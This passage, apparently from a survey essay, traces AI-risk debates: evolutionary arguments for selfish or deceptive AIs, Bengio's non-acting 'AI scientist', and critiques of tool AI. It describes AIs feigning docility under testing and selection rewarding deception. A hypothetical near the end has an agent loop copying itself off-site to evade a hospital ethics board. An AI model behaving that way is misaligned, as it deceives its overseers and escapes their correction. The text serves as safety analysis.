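Yudkowsky's post also asked whether perfect copying would end evolution. He considered a proposal to encrypt the instructions that self-copying machines pass on, so that changing even one bit would scramble them completely. A copy would then be either exact or useless. With almost no variation there is almost no covariance, and nothing evolves. An AI that cared about its goals would have its own reason to take such precautions, since it would want its successors to share those goals. On this view, an AI that started out kind to people would not have selfish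 descendants.

But perfect copying only stops new types from appearing. It doesn't remove existing differences, and in the first example above, where every copy is exact, selfish AIs still reach half the population in 23 rounds. The commenter made a similar point about space colonization. If one rare type of colonizer uses up resources faster than the others, it may come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complex. Yudkowsky's encrypted machines are safe from this because they are all copies of one design. Error-free copying would protect AIs in the same way if one careful developer made all of them, but Hendrycks expects many developers, some of them careless.

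### Breeding and wild selection

LeCun has argued that AIs will have no survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University who writes about evolution, had assumed much the same. Boudry (2025) writes in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks's paper seemed to confirm his worst fears, so he tried to refute it. He worked with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who was much more worried about AI than he was.

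In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

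They call a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. AIs were still domesticated at the time of writing, because people decided which models to develop and release, and GPT-4 had not competed in the wild and produced GPT-5 by itself. They also argue that AI development differs from biological evolution because companies constantly borrow ideas from one another, which leaves no clean lines of descent, and because engineers who understand something about their product can redesign large parts of it at once instead of waiting for small random changes.

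Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible, just as some people breed dogs to fight. But Boudry adds that even a hostile government has no use for a weapon that turns on its makers. The commanders Hendrycks describes don't want such a weapon either, but they accept a risk of getting one because they think the alternative is certain defeat.

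Hendrycks had foreseen the objection about breeding. In an appendix, he writes that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection is not very useful. A developer who breeds selfishness out of an AI may have a less successful product, while somebody else sells the selfish version. By the time people notice the problem, they may depend too heavily on the AI to withdraw it.

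Boudry and Friederich answer that markets often make dangerous products safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that operators would neglect safety to save money. Boudry and Friederich give regulation much of the credit. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand what goes on inside it. Still, they note that breeders, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, worked for millennia without knowing any genetics.

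Buyers learn quickly which potatoes and planes to avoid, because somebody who eats a poisonous potato falls ill and everyone hears about a plane crash. An AI that deceives its owner, however, may leave no such evidence. An AI may also cheat other people for its owner's benefit, which gives the owner little reason to replace it. The market examples therefore support Boudry and Friederich where buyers suffer from a product's faults and can recognize them, but they are much less relevant to the hidden or profitable selfishness that worries Hendrycks.

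Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI which understood how people were testing it would pretend to be docile. But they argue that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For Darwinian evolution to produce such AIs, they would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive over many generations, without their designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They set aside the possibility that instrumental convergence makes AIs selfish without any evolution, and they say their argument does not rule out other catastrophes involving deception.

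Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs escaped human control and began to copy themselves, blind selection among them could produce exactly the creatures he describes. Such AIs would have gone feral, like escaped farm animals. Even then, the two think very intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would no longer be natural selection, though it might not be any better for people.

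Boudry admits that breeding has limits, since dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Because AIs have no wild ancestors, he thinks developers should aim to build systems with no instinct for self-preservation at all. His model is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and recommends the best cuts. Writing the paper made Friederich less worried about evolution, though he still worries about other ways AI could go wrong, and it made Boudry take the evolutionary danger more seriously.

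### The request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent and offered to talk him down to 79 percent. He asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists routinely do. Cowen thought verbal arguments were not enough when the future of the world was at stake.

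Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. The first was that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. Few people want a ruthless assistant. The second was that people can give AIs contracts that reward results, as employers do with workers they can't constantly watch. A risk-averse AI might do less under such a contract than its employer would like, but it would still do a fair amount. If AIs shirked completely, people would stop investing in them.

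Hendrycks's paper has a partial answer to each. People do copy the AIs that please them, but an AI can please them by merely seeming useful. And his point about trading favors applies to contracts too, because a contract gives an AI a reason to cooperate only while people can measure its work and withhold something it wants. Neither answer is the model Cowen asked for, and without one it is hard to say how much seeming useful matters compared with being useful.

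Three years later, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presented a model with something like Cowen's first assumption. Kenneth Harris, of University College London's institute of neurology, starts from the fact that AIs already play a substantial part in designing the next generation. In his model, each AI proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on its own program. People can't control these proposals, but they decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get, which is the model's measure of fitness. A program that disappears never returns, so the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree.

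The model's first result is that fitness need not increase, because each AI might design a slightly worse successor. How well a line of AIs does in the long run depends on its fitness multiplied across many generations, so one good generation is not enough. A line whose fitness alternates between 4 and 0.5 doubles every two generations, while a line that stays at 2 quadruples, even though the first has the higher ordinary average.

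Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which makes only further exact copies. He proves that, under these conditions, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable design. In this model, exact copying has the opposite effect from the one it has among Yudkowsky's encrypted machines. It makes selection more reliable, because the locked copies preserve every improvement while other AIs keep trying new designs.

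Finally, Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, real capability and deception of the people who judge the AIs, which evolve independently. An honest AI that scores 10 for capability and 0 for deception then gets less computing power than a less capable rival that scores 9 and 3, because the rival's total is 12. If 10 and 3 are the highest scores that any design can reach, the population eventually approaches both, so selection maximizes deception as well as capability.

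This result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception increases fitness. If judges caught most deceivers and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception, as in the earlier example where developers delete selfish copies. But the result does weaken Boudry and Friederich's case. The people in Harris's model completely control which AIs reproduce, so the AIs are domesticated by the two philosophers' own definition. The AIs still become deceptive because their breeders reward the behavior they observe.

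Harris suggests using automatic performance tests instead of human judgment to allocate computing power. AIs might still cheat on the tests, but they would no longer gain anything by fooling people. He also warns that high average fitness may not be enough if a single bad AI can cause a catastrophe. The AIs in his model never communicate, form alliances, borrow each other's code, or change their behavior in response to what people do, and he calls his conclusions provisional. The model also has no contracts, so Cowen's second request is still unanswered.

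### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks did not think the outcome was inevitable. He proposed several layers of protection and compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

The first layer is to give AIs better motives. An AI could consult an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, perhaps 40 percent for utilitarians, 30 percent for Kantians and 30 percent for virtue ethicists. The delegates would bargain, so that no single theory could push the AI to an extreme. For AIs that only pretend to have good motives, he suggested tools for inspecting an AI's inner workings and an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks each action the AI is considering and blocks the immoral ones.

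The next layer is institutions. Hendrycks wanted AIs with different goals to band together, with people's help, against any AI that tried to seize power, as early human groups did against would-be tyrants. He called this alliance a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the rest combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against humans. He also wanted governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since people could not easily shut down or redesign an AI that had a right to exist.

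Hendrycks's own argument suggests that some of these measures would be weak if developers adopted them voluntarily. A firm that installs an artificial conscience gives up any profit its AI could have made by cheating, which gives an advantage to rivals without one. He therefore urged companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". In the terms of Price's equation, they would have to make selfishness a net disadvantage for every developer at once.

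## Welcome, credit and citation in 2023

On 1 May 2023, a few weeks after Hendrycks posted his paper on natural selection, the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Six days later Bengio published the first of two essays on how AI might go wrong. Forum readers mostly welcomed both men, but some noticed that the newcomers' ideas looked familiar, which raised the question of who deserved credit for them.

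### Hinton leaves Google

*Geoff Hinton Quits Google* (Shai, 2023) reported the news on LessWrong the same day. Hinton had told the Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. One commenter answered that Hinton was among the few people who could not use that excuse. The commenter had a point, since Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. Another reader quoted the 2015 conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, and added that Hinton seemed "more responsible now".

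Others looked at Hinton's record as a forecaster. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. One commenter thought Hinton had been mostly right about the software and completely wrong about the profession. The commenter wrote that when deep learning saved ophthalmologists time, they did more work.

One reader urged the alignment community to contact Hinton and "coordinate messaging", because he had suddenly become the most prominent and credible public voice on AI risk. Another replied that Yudkowsky had approached him on Twitter "pretty much immediately". The first reader did not know whether Hinton had seen the message and hoped somebody would try harder. Hinton would have been hard to reach that week. According to Fortune (2023), he said he had received a request to talk every two minutes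 since announcing his resignation.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, a commenter hoped somebody could get Hinton to talk for three hours or more with Christiano or another experienced alignment researcher. Neither this commenter nor the one who wanted to coordinate messages suggested that longtime researchers might learn from Hinton.

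### Bengio's two essays

Bengio's first essay, *AI Scientists*, came out on 7 May. It proposed an AI that forms theories and answers questions without acting in the world. Forum readers saw at once that this resembled tool AI, but they were still encouraged. One thought the essay and Hinton's statements might mark a "sea change" among the most respected researchers. Another wanted somebody to fund work on the idea at Bengio's laboratory. A third pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, had already given Bengio's institute a grant for AI safety research in 2017. A fourth asked whether that grant had produced anything useful.

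The second essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, followed on 22 May. Bengio argued in numbered steps. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people because of technological advantages that brains lack. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does so. If its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity, it could behave in catastrophically harmful ways.

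Bengio then described how people might build such a system. Somebody might do it deliberately, out of hatred. A company or an army might do it by accident, if the system adopted a harmful subgoal to achieve a harmless goal. Competition might also favor ever more autonomous systems, and here he cited Hendrycks's new paper.

The pseudonymous LessWrong user harfe (2023) reposted the whole essay the next day in *Yoshua Bengio*. One commenter remembered asking Bengio about existential risk after a tutorial at a Canadian AI conference in 2014. Bengio had jokingly asked whether the commenter was a journalist, then said something to the effect that AI was still very far from such concerns. The commenter was glad to see him take the risk much more seriously. Another commenter gave Krueger, Bengio's former student, "a lot of credit" for the change. Bengio had thanked Krueger and Hinton for comments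 on his draft.

The criticism in the *Yoshua Bengio* thread was mild. One reader wished the essay had discussed inner misalignment, in which training gives a system a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Somebody replied that this was part of the general problem of not knowing how to align AI, and that adding more would make the essay a worse introduction. Another reader welcomed Bengio's remark that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, and called the point "in want of a champion". This suggests that Bengio had done more than repeat the forums' favorite arguments.

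Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found a larger gap in the argument. To cause a catastrophe, a rogue AI would have to overpower humanity at the time it appears, when people will have other advanced AIs to help them, rather than humanity as it was in 2023. One commenter noted that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the risk in 2022, had made a similar step-by-step argument but included a separate step on whether rogue AIs would cause a catastrophe.

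Within weeks, some longtime researchers cited Bengio's essay in a paper as a clear and concise statement of the danger from a single misaligned AI.

### Complaints about credit

Forum writers mostly complained about credit indirectly, by saying which ideas Bengio's resembled and leaving readers to conclude that he should have known about them. The fullest example is *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, an Alignment Forum post that went through his first essay section by section. It compared his proposal to tool AI, oracle AI, "simulators" (a forum term for models that imitate many characters without having goals of their own), and plans by OpenAI and Conjecture, a London alignment company. But the post did not accuse Bengio of failing to cite anyone. Its main objection was that people with bad ethics could do great harm with an AI that only answers questions.

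A more pointed complaint came from people who worked on AI's present harms. HeraldNet's *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner* quotes Meredith Whittaker, a former research manager at Google who now runs the messaging app Signal. In 2018 she helped organize a mass walkout at Google, and then had to spend thousands of dollars on lawyers. Two years later, Google fired the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell after they released a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias, environmental damage and the difficulty of understanding what the models do. These critics had faced consequences for speaking out while Hinton still worked at the company. Their complaint was about who took risks and when, not about who first described a rogue superintelligence.

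### Why a scientist could miss the forums

Longtime researchers already had a reputation problem before 2023. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Many of these academics had probably never read the arguments. A LessWrong user's girlfriend, who had just come back from a major machine learning conference, estimated that less than an eighteenth of the content concerned safety. According to the user, nobody there mentioned LessWrong or Yudkowsky, even to attack them.

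Krueger was well placed to see both sides. He became a professor at Cambridge after his doctorate and later moved to the University of Montreal, and he also posted on LessWrong for years, at first as "capybaralet". In an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he discussed how academics saw alignment research and how to explain it to them.

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged forum writers to make their work legible to academics. Hendrycks and Woodside had also tried to connect the two groups, with *Pragmatic AI Safety* in 2022. But readers who replied to Krueger thought that academics should copy the forums instead. A writer who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown". The argument was that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anybody can read and join the discussion under a blog post.

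Bengio's essays each drew comments from forum readers within about a day, which shows the advantage of fast public discussion. But it helps only people who know where to find it. A scientist who searches journals and conference proceedings will find little of what LessWrong has published, and the forums' vocabulary makes that work harder to recognize. One forum writer blamed the field's incentives, arguing that without agreed measures of success, people gain status by announcing new research directions and inventing terminology.

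Forum writers also neglected academic work. In July 2024 Krueger pointed LessWrong readers to a machine learning paper on stealing data which, he said, provided a construction for "gradient hacking", the forums' name for a model manipulating its own training. The forums had treated this mainly as a theoretical danger, but the paper showed how part of it might be done while addressing an apparently unrelated security problem. Its relevance would not have been obvious to anyone searching for the forum term.

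### What the newcomers cited

Bengio's reference lists are a more direct test of the complaint. The table shows the number of entries for Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MIRI's own publications and posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, excluding links in the text.

| Work | References | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | MIRI | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Scientists*, 7 May 2023 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
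| *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, 22 May 2023 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Managing extreme AI risks*, May 2024 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four references in *AI Scientists* are to technical work on machine learning, and Bengio co-wrote two of them. In the text he strongly recommends Russell's *Human Compatible*, but he names nobody who had already proposed an AI that only answers questions. He later rewrote the essay, adding a scheme for checking an AI's actions before it carries them out, but kept the same four references.

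The second essay, published 15 days after the first, credits earlier work better. Five of its nine references are to people who already worked on the dangers of advanced AI: Russell, Hendrycks, Bostrom, Roman Yampolskiy, and Stuart Armstrong with Xavier O'Rorke. Armstrong was an Oxford researcher and a longtime LessWrong writer. Bengio cites Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper on the safe use of oracles and says that the idea of non-agent AI "was discussed earlier". Forum readers had pointed out the resemblance between the publication of the two essays, but there is no evidence that they prompted the citation.

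Bengio's one reference to Bostrom is less of a tribute, citing him as someone who sees the risk as a reason to consider a global dictatorship that watches every citizen second by second. In the LessWrong copy, Bengio only warns against such solutions. On his own site, he added that he did not think one would even work, because a government with that much power would prioritize keeping it over preventing a catastrophe. The current version of *How Rogue AIs may Arise* has eight references, dropping a book on group agency and keeping all five works on AI risk.

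Some of the essay's vaguer acknowledgments would have annoyed a longtime researcher more than the missing names. Bengio cited Wikipedia for the claim that over two decades of work had shown alignment to be difficult. He credited "the AI safety literature" with many examples of unintended consequences, then described an AI that turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure, without saying whose example it was. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a version of it, but Russell's textbook credits an older one to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, so the idea did not originate on the forums either.

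Bengio was more specific in June 2023. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* answered the suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine, and referred readers to Oliver Sourbut by name. Sourbut had recently listed reasons on LessWrong why unplugging might fail: an AI might gain power too quickly or without anyone noticing, it might copy itself, or people might depend on it too much to let anyone turn it off. Bengio still attributed instrumental convergence only to "the AI safety literature". He named Russell several times, including for the comparison with gorillas, which people are driving to extinction without meaning to. In August Bengio wrote that he had begun reading more about AI safety and had concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Russell was the only person he named from that reading.

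The largest reference list is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper in *Science* by 25 authors, including Russell and Krueger. The paper cites none of the people or places counted in the table. They write in the abstract that researchers have warned of extreme risks from AI, and the note to that sentence points to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk. A reader who followed the note would not learn that anybody had issued such a warning before 2023.

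But the paper does cite many longtime researchers for work they had published in academic form. Christiano co-wrote four of the cited works, and Krueger co-wrote five. The paper cites work by Alexander Turner, a prolific forum writer, and his co-authors for the claim that an AI might seek power as a means to some other end. It cites work led by Evan Hubinger, who was previously at MIRI, for the possibility that a model might fake good behavior during tests. It also cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch paper on machines that avoid human intervention, but not the 2015 MIRI paper that had already described the shutdown problem.

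These choices fit Krueger's advice rather well. The authors gave credit to longtime researchers who wrote conventional academic papers, and much less to the essays in which some of the ideas first appeared. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. A count of academic publications would miss most of the work published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so the habit of favoring academic papers, which kept forum writers out of the references, probably also made their field look smaller than it was.

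Bengio did change his practice for his own proposal. When he and his colleagues set out the Scientist AI design at length in February 2025, they cited the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on oracles, an early version of the idea. That paper had concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

### Credit and correctness

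The missing citations in Bengio's first essay were a fault that his later essays only partly corrected. Missing citations are unfair to earlier writers and make it harder for readers to find the objections those writers have already heard, but they don't affect whether a design is safe.

It also doesn't prove that Bengio took the idea from the forums. In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, a Spanish newspaper quoted him as saying that people should build machines that assist them, not independent beings. The technical part of *AI Scientists* grew out of his own research on neural networks that keep track of many possible explanations at once. But he had also read Russell and talked with Krueger for years. He most likely knew the general worry, arrived at much of the remedy through his own research, and learned afterwards how many people had already reached it.

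It would be much more serious if Bengio had repeated a mistake that longtime researchers had already identified. His second essay seemed to do this, because it didn't explain why friendly AIs would fail to stop a rogue one. He gave an explanation a month later in the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He agreed that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help against a rogue AI of similar intelligence, but he worried most that somebody might find a better algorithm, scale it up, and suddenly have a system far ahead of all the others.

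Bengio had also seen at least part of the old objection to tool AI. Even the first version of *AI Scientists* conceded that instructions for building a safe system would not stop people from building unsafe ones, especially if those gave them an advantage in war or business. In the FAQ, he added that it would not be hard to write a program that asks a harmless oracle how to achieve a goal and then acts on the answers. Auto-GPT, released in the spring of 2023, already did this with ChatGPT. Bengio thought the only reason it was not yet dangerous was that ChatGPT was not smarter than people.

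## Bengio's first "AI scientist" proposal and the case against tool AI

In *AI Scientists*, his essay of 7 May 2023, Bengio proposed getting many of the benefits of advanced AI from machines that never act. He modeled them on an ideal scientist, who builds theories to explain observations and answers questions about them. People would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Bengio still wanted more research on alignment, but argued that such machines would "completely avoid the issue".

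Longtime researchers had been arguing about a similar idea since 2011, and most of the objections Bengio heard in 2023 came from that debate.

### Inference without action

The design relies on Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for revising beliefs using evidence. Suppose two theories of a disease start out equally likely. In one, an infection causes the disease, and an antibiotic cures 90 percent of patients. In the other, something else causes it, and the antibiotic does nothing, but 30 percent of patients recover anyway. Two patients take the antibiotic and both recover. The probability of that result is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the infection theory and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under the other theory. The infection theory is now nine times as likely as the other, so its posterior (its probability after the evidence) is 0.9.

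An ideal scientist who has to predict whether a third patient will recover doesn't simply pick the better theory. The scientist averages the predictions of both, giving each theory a weight equal to its posterior: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. In general, adding up over all the theories,

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Real questions involve far too many theories for a computer to list. Bengio therefore wanted to train a large neural network to produce one theory at a time, each about as often as its posterior probability, so the infection theory would come up roughly nine times in ten. Another network could learn to approximate the averaged answers directly. He wrote that such networks are guaranteed to converge on the Bayesian answers as they get larger and train for longer, though we can't tell from this how close a particular network has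 come. Their training would aim only at truth, in the probabilistic sense, not at pleasing people or achieving anything in the world.

Bengio acknowledged that these machines could not do household tasks such as washing dishes, but they could work out how diseases operate or which materials would capture carbon dioxide, and suggest experiments for people to run. He called systems that act on their own "executives", and his argument implied that powerful ones should be banned unless proven safe. He cited international agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as precedents, but questioned whether the current world order allowed enough coordination. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023), in his own newsletter, *Import AI 329*, explained that coordination would be hard because people already know how to build agents, and agents will probably help their owners make money and win wars.

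One LessWrong reader couldn't tell why the AI scientist was supposed to be safe. It might be safe because it could not act, so that even a hostile one would fail to do harm, or because it had no motive for harm, so that its answers were unlikely to contain a trap. The reader also asked whether it would be allowed to write large programs that people would run after a quick look at the code. Bengio's essay appeals to both kinds of safety, and the older objections to tool AI cast doubt on both.

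### Karnofsky's case for tools

LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry credits the term to Karnofsky, who developed the idea while arguing with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early supporter of work on AI risk. They talked by phone in May 2011 and continued by email for weeks. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the Singularity Institute's notion of "friendly AI" would apply to whatever actually happened.

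In emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later made public, Karnofsky sketched his tool as a few lines of code. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcome by what the user wants, and reports the action with the best score. He thought only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

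Holden Karnofsky published his argument for tool AI in 2012 as part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, and a LessWrong user reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky insisted that his tool would have no goals, unlike an oracle, which people lock in a box because it might pursue its goals if it got out. The tool would show its reasoning, and people could use it to test ideas about safe AI before anyone built an agent.

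Some critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could work with the data it had and, if it needed more, report what to collect and why. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the world would need security measures to stop such people. Bengio's proposed ban on "executive" AIs is one such measure.

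### "Just more English"

Yudkowsky replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought that a machine that only shows people plans sounds safe because it is described in English, and that the danger becomes visible when someone tries to write the mathematics.

Karnofsky's program considers every possible action, but no real program could. Even for a Rubik's Cube, where a proposed solution is easy to check, researchers needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves always suffice. A program planning for real-world problems would need clever search methods, and its plan would depend on what those methods could easily find as well as on what the user wanted. Yudkowsky counted four parts of the design that nobody knew how to build: those that would understand the user's wishes, model the world, search for plans and explain them.

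Explaining a recommendation is harder than it looks. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds as predicted. The designers might respond by scoring plans partly on how accurately the user understands them. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of what could then go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports, with 99.999 percent reliability, that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

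Yudkowsky did not say that this particular failure was certain, and he allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best approach. But he objected that calling it a tool did nothing to make it safe, and that the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else was "just more English".

The example of the patient is more damaging to Karnofsky's program than to Bengio's network, because it assumes a machine that chooses what to report based on the effects of reporting it. Bengio's scientist is supposed to answer 0.84 because that is the average, regardless of how the patient responds. A LessWrong commenter argued similarly in 2012 that a machine would give self-fulfilling answers only if its designers had it take the effects of its own output into account. Critics later questioned whether training for prediction can itself produce an agent.

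But both designs have the problem that people can't check the answers. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher whose work on oracles Bengio later cited, argued that a tool has to summarize its plans for people, and that the rules for summarizing become the new safety problem. Those rules determine whether a summary mentions a side effect that people would care about. People can't pick good rules by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Armstrong thought the best they could do was check a few of them, which was better than letting an agent loose but "hardly weighty as a security measure".

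### Gwern's two arguments

The LessWrong user who reposted Bengio's essay considered Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) the best response to this kind of proposal. Gwern's essay repeats some of the doubts about safety, but mainly argues that people who have tool AIs will not stick with them.

Its economic argument is that the better an AI becomes, the more speed its owner gives up by keeping a person in charge of it. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slower parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose an AI needs an hour to make a plan and a person needs an hour to check it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a later AI plans 100 times as fast, the process takes just over an hour with the person and 36 seconds without, so removing the person makes it about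 100 times as fast.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement in the software can make the firm more than twice as fast. Profitable firms therefore keep few people involved, and when something breaks, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012, losses mount while those people try to understand what is happening. They also tend to lose their skills, like drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking. The US Air Force had so much trouble finding enough drone pilots that, on Gwern's account, operational pressure was slowly reducing the human operators to approving the machines' decisions automatically. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters can delay the removal of humans from such decisions, "but the pressure will always be there."

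The other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their data, while an ordinary learning program takes whatever people give it. If a program has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn almost nothing from another dog photograph and would do better to ask for cats. The gain can be very large. Finding a material's melting point to within one degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, takes on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because each test halves the range.

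The essay also cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that no human game had contained. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always at least match a tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when doing nothing is best.

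Gwern suggests calling even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, a "secret agent" because it tries out actions in the world and learns from what happens, though its designers meant it to be a tool. Google presumably keeps testing changes on its users to find out what makes them use the service more. Drivers also follow the directions, which alters the traffic, and their phones report the new traffic back to Google.

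The learning argument is weaker against Bengio's proposal than it first appears. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine and how long to process it. An AI scientist could do all of these without affecting anybody. AlphaGo's games against itself also took place inside a computer. The difficulty comes when learning requires experiments in the outside world. Bengio, much like Karnofsky, answered that the machine would suggest experiments and people would run them. This could yield the same knowledge more slowly, so the learning argument becomes another argument about speed.

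Language models also complicated the debate, because GPT-3 and its successors gained most of their broad abilities by predicting text that people had chosen for them. A LessWrong writer, asked about Gwern's essay, replied that agents would certainly be useful, but that large models trained on fixed data would continue to do the intellectual "heavy lifting". By 2023 that looked like a good description of the best systems. To Gwern, however, GPT-3's skill at imitating agents, learned entirely from prediction, made the worry about agents appearing inside tools seem much less theoretical.

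### From a question to an agent

Even a perfect AI scientist can become part of an agent. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI scientist how likely a drug is to cure a disease, and it outputs 84 percent. The doctor then asks for the best way to find a better cure. The answer is now a plan, perhaps to buy forty compounds, test them on cells and start a trial of the best three.

A plan the AI produces might itself call for an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post on a later version of the proposal, points out that the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" could include building an agent to do it. Armstrong had given a reason to expect this in *Tools want to become agents*, arguing that a good plan uses its owner's resources, including the AI itself, as effectively as possible.

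But somebody can build the agent without any such suggestion. A programmer at the hospital, tired of carrying out the plans by hand, could write a short program that gives the network the goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, then prompts it for the next action that would make a cure most likely. The program would carry out that action by sending an email, placing an order or instructing a laboratory robot, then add the result to the record and repeat the process.

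The network has not changed. It still has no goals and only answers questions truthfully. But the network and the program together now choose actions for their effects, which makes them an agent.

Now suppose the hospital's ethics board is considering stopping the trial. The network correctly estimates that the chance of a cure is 60 percent if the program waits for the board, and 70 percent if it first copies itself and its data to a computer outside the hospital. The program picks the option with the higher chance, so it evades the board for the same reason that Russell's coffee machine disables the person near its switch. The programmer wrote nothing about survival, and the network's accuracy makes the escape more likely to work.

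Tallinn had described such a loop in 2011. He imagined a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether it would be easy to turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent this way, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky was more worried that a greedy person would use the tool to take over the world, and thought that such a person would be foolish to let it act by itself. The programmer in the hospital, though, only wants to save time.

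The loop removes both kinds of safety that the LessWrong reader had asked about. Although the network itself can't act and has no motive, the program acts for it, toward a goal the programmer supplied. A person could still approve every action, but would then become the slow step in Gwern's calculation and might not understand the more ingenious actions.

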